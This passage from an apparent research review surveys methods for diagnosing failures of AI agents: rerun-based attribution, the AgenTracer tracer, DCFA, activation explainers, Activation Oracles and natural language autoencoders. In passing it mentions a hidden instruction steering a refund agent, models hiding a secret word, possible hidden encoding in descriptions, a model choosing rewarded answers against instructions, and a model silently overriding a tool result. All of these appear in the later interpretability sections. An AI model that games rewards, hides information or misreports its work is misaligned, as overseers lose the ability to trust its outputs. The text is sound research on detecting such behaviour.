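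| Programming | execution | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | 384 of 478 (80.3%) |
| Web questions | prediction | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | 28 of 162 (17.3%) |
| Medical browsing | prediction | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | 21 of 315 (6.7%) |

Nearly two thirds of the repairs therefore depend on a prediction. On the one benchmark with real execution, CausalFlow did much worse than Self-Refine, a simpler method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, although Self-Refine made larger edits. (The programming figures also contain an error, since the paper lists 947 problems but 523 passes and 488 failures.)

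In mathematics, CausalFlow's repairs only recovered the accuracy lost by requiring the agent to write its work as labelled steps. That requirement lowered the agent's initial accuracy from 88.1 to 75.0 per cent, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1 per cent.

Even a genuine repair shows where a run could have been fixed, which may not be where it went wrong. For example, correcting the last step by supplying the right answer would count as a repair, even if the mistake came earlier.

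### What reruns cost, and when they are impossible

If CAR reruns a ten-step run 20 times from every step, the agent has to take 1,100 new steps, as many as in 110 complete runs. For a hundred-step run, it has to take 101,000, as many as in 1,010 complete runs. Shapley values with 50 random orders would take 50 times as many. The computation grows even faster than the number of steps because an agent typically resends its whole history with each request, as Liu and Li (2026) point out for coding agents in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*.

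Some runs can't be repeated. Liu and Li list three obstacles: hidden state, irreversible operations and external services that change over time. A faithful rerun needs a snapshot of the environment and its random seeds, which a text record doesn't contain. Rerunning a real refund or file deletion also risks issuing a second refund or deleting something else, and Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

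The model itself may not repeat its actions either, because hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. CAR therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. According to Shah, a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed repeats its actions exactly.

### A tracer that learns from replays

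A trained explainer can learn from reruns in a safe test environment and then diagnose new failures from their records alone. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one for systems in which several language-model agents take turns. It identifies the agent and the step responsible for the "decisive error", which they define as the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

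The training labels come from both failed and successful runs. For a failed run, a language model that has the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns from there. If the rerun still fails, the model corrects the second step instead, continuing through the steps until a rerun succeeds. For a successful run, the researchers corrupt a random action and rerun. If the run now fails, the corrupted step is the label. Six multi-agent systems and six datasets of programming, mathematics and general tasks produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

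Planted faults give reliable labels because the researchers know where they put them. Labels from failed runs are less reliable because a rerun also redoes every later step. If this procedure starts with the refund agent's look-up, rerunning from there avoids the refund 60 per cent of the time, so the procedure labels the look-up as the fault even though it needs no correction. Shah picks the last step with a clear effect to avoid this mistake.

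AgenTracer's published algorithm also reruns each step only once, so a chance success can put the error label on the wrong step. Suppose a rerun succeeds by chance 10 per cent of the time and the real error is at step 8. The chance that one of the seven earlier steps gets the label is then $1-0.9^7$, or 52 per cent. Several reruns with and without the correction would reduce this problem but take several times as much computation.

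Zhang and colleagues used the labels to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. For each record, the model writes eight diagnoses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Half the reward is for naming the right agent and half for getting close to the right step:

$$R=\tfrac12\,e^{-(\hat t-t^*)^2/2}+\tfrac12\,[\hat\imath=i^*],$$

where $\hat t$ and $\hat\imath$ are the step and agent that the model names, $t^*$ and $i^*$ are the labels, and the bracket is 1 if the agents match and 0 otherwise. A diagnosis with the right agent and a step one place off earns 0.80. A diagnosis in the wrong format earns nothing.

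### How well the tracer does on new systems

The main test is Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. One part of the benchmark comes from a hand-built system and the other from automatically constructed ones. None of its runs were in AgenTracer's training data. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses when the models aren't shown the correct answer to the task.

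| Model | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Automated: agent | Automated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a tracer | 39.5 | 3.5 | 60.3 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 65.1 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |

Training made Qwen3-8B about six times as accurate at finding the step. But the trained model, AgenTracer, clearly beats Claude Sonnet 4 only at naming the agent. At finding the step, Claude is slightly ahead on the automated part and AgenTracer leads on the hand-built part. The percentages for the hand-built part fit a set of 58 runs, so that lead is 12 correct steps to 11. Matching a much larger model is still useful, since anyone with suitable hardware can run a model of this size privately. But AgenTracer names the wrong step in most runs, so a developer should treat its diagnosis as a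 suggestion.

Shah cites a best step-level accuracy of about 14 per cent for language-model judges on Who&When. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher in 2025 results, and newer models probably do better still. The benchmark's labels come from human judgement rather than reruns, so a high score means agreement with the annotators.

Zhang and colleagues also gave AgenTracer's written reasoning to three multi-agent systems after they failed, and let them try again for up to three rounds. Performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent, with the largest gain for MaAS, a system that supplied no training data. Feedback from CRITIC, an older method using GPT-4.1, made MaAS worse on general tasks. AgenTracer's feedback is evidently useful, but it contains a whole explanation as well as a step number. Comparing it with similar feedback about a step that did not cause the failure would show how much the correct diagnosis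 matters.

The paper does not report the total compute spent on labels and training, so we can't calculate how many runs a trained tracer would have to explain before it used less compute than replaying them. The stronger argument for a trained tracer is that it works on runs nobody can repeat.

### Imagining the rerun instead

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both reruns and training. They object that a fine-tuned tracer needs expensive labels and repeated retraining. In their method, a language model lists suspicious steps and links two steps if it judges that the earlier one was necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses these links to propose a decisive error, then examines the steps connected to it. To test a step, the model corrects the record up to that point, leaves the later steps as they were, and predicts how the run would end.

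This raised step-level accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27 per cent over the best earlier methods in the comparison. Focusing on a few linked steps should help with long records, where earlier methods did badly: according to Wang and colleagues, their accuracy fell from about 15 per cent on ten-step runs to almost zero near a hundred steps.

They call the method "counterfactual-inspired", which is fair because it doesn't rerun the agent. Correcting the refund agent's decision would leave a record in which it refuses the refund and then issues it anyway. It isn't clear what outcome a model should predict from such a record. The method also uses the correct answer to the task, which people often don't have when an agent fails in real use.

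*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also trains a predictor on offline replays, but uses it to estimate whether a lesson stored from past runs is risky to reuse.

### Predicting what an internal change would do

All of these methods treat the language model as a unit, so they can identify the decision to refund but not what happened inside the model at that point. To study that, researchers train explainers on the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another.

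*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model, the explainer, to predict the results of experiments on a fixed target model. In one experiment, activation patching, the researchers give the target model "Paris is the capital of", which it would normally continue with "France". They replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, for example to "Italy". The explainer receives the original sentence, the inserted activations and their location, and learns to predict whether the answer changes and to what.

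A second experiment adds a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question. The explainer predicts whether the target's answer would change without the hint. Like the hidden instruction in the refund example, the hint is text that may have influenced the model's output.

The target in the table is Qwen3-8B. The figures are the percentages of new cases in which the explainer got the whole prediction right.

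| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of the hint cases, although the answer changed in about half, so asking a model whether a hint influenced it is a poor test.

These labels record interventions on the target model, so they are stronger evidence than a person's or a model's opinion. But the explainer saves little or no computation. Running the target twice, with and without the hint, shows the hint's effect exactly, while an explainer of the same size must generate an answer that is wrong in about one case in six.

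The saving is larger in a third task, describing features. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to some kind of content, such as the names of cities. The slow way to describe one is to compare candidate descriptions with the feature's behaviour over many texts. On new features, an explainer trained from Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, while copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 59. On complete activations, which the explainer had never seen in training, it scored 50 and copying scored 39 on a different measure.

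With 0.8 per cent of the training features, it reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores. An explainer trained from Qwen3-8B reached 24 to 66 per cent of its final scores, which were lower.

### Why a copy does better, and who can make one

Li and colleagues describe the copy's advantage as privileged access to its own internals. They acknowledge that "self-explanation" is a loose term for this, because the target stays fixed and only the copy learns to explain.

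The copy's advantage seems to come from having similar activations. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as the copy did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse. Its score on complete activations rose from 13 to 34 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's, but the copy scored 50. A different model has to learn to process activations that the copy's initial weights can already process.

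Somebody who can only send inputs to an agent and read its outputs is at a disadvantage, because they can't copy its weights, patch its activations or feed those activations to an explainer. They could still collect labels by removing parts of the input, and train a different model on them. In the hint experiment, using a different model lowered the exact-match score from 83.4 to 58.1, though a model closely related to the target might do better.

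The company that owns the weights is therefore in the best position to build the explainer, even when an outside auditor has more reason to want one. If the company ran it on the auditor's behalf, the auditor could check predictions about the input by sending queries, but would have to trust the company about internal changes. Li and colleagues say that explainers' answers need checking with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

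### Asking questions about activations

An Activation Oracle answers open questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one by copying the model and training a small set of added weights. The oracle receives activations in place of some words, along with a question such as whether the text that produced them was positive. About a million training examples cover questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the text just before or after the activations.

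Training took 10 graphics-processor hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is fairly little for a tool that accepts any question. The oracle can also explain fine-tuned versions of the target without retraining. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. It therefore handled changes to the target better than AHA, whose quick maps missed the white circle that a retrained classifier had learned to rely on. But 21 per cent is still low, and the oracle gives an answer even when it has little information to base it on.

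Karvonen and colleagues scored the answers against facts they already knew, such as the secret word. They did not change the activations to see whether the information affected the model's behaviour, and they say their approach gives up the ability to check hypotheses through targeted interventions. An oracle's correct answer shows that the information could be recovered from the activations, but the model may not have used it.

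In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem, which they call text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader would, without learning anything about the model's reasoning. They therefore wrote training questions about what the model would say next that are hard to answer from the preceding text. This and other changes raised the chance-adjusted score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, but they call the improvement in capability marginal and report that the oracles hallucinate frequently.

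Asking several times helps show which answers are reliable. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but this left 19.4 per cent of the cases. As with the selective methods for classifiers, an investigator would need a slower method for the rest.

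### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions with known answers. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one network describes an activation $h$ in words, and another tries to rebuild $h$ from the description $z$ alone. Both start from the target's weights. With $R$ as the rebuilding network, training minimises

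$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2 .$$

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The paper instead measures how well the networks can rebuild the activation from the description. After initial training on text summaries, the networks accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60 to 80 per cent.

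Training two networks together raises the problem that Jethani and colleagues found in L2X, where the position of a single pixel came to stand for a digit. The describing network could likewise hide information in its choice of words or the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The activations rebuilt from the altered descriptions were only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

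The descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentions. A claim is more likely to be true if it concerns a broad theme rather than a detail, or if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

Unlike the work on Activation Oracles, this paper tests some descriptions by intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, the description suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed the related words to match. They then rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common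 endings.

The other test is more convincing. The model had to give an odd number but could see from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. Adding the resulting difference vector made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, although the edit never told the model to choose an odd number.

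Both results show that the edited text produces an activation with roughly the intended effect. They are weaker evidence that the original description was correct, because the added vector might introduce "penalty" even if the original activation didn't represent a reward. Making the same edit on a prompt that doesn't mention a reward would help distinguish these possibilities.

In the case most relevant to agents, the researchers rigged a tool that the model had to use for a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the tool returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which uses gradients to estimate how internal features affect the output, supported this account. Suppressing the stored answer and running the model again would be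 a more direct test.
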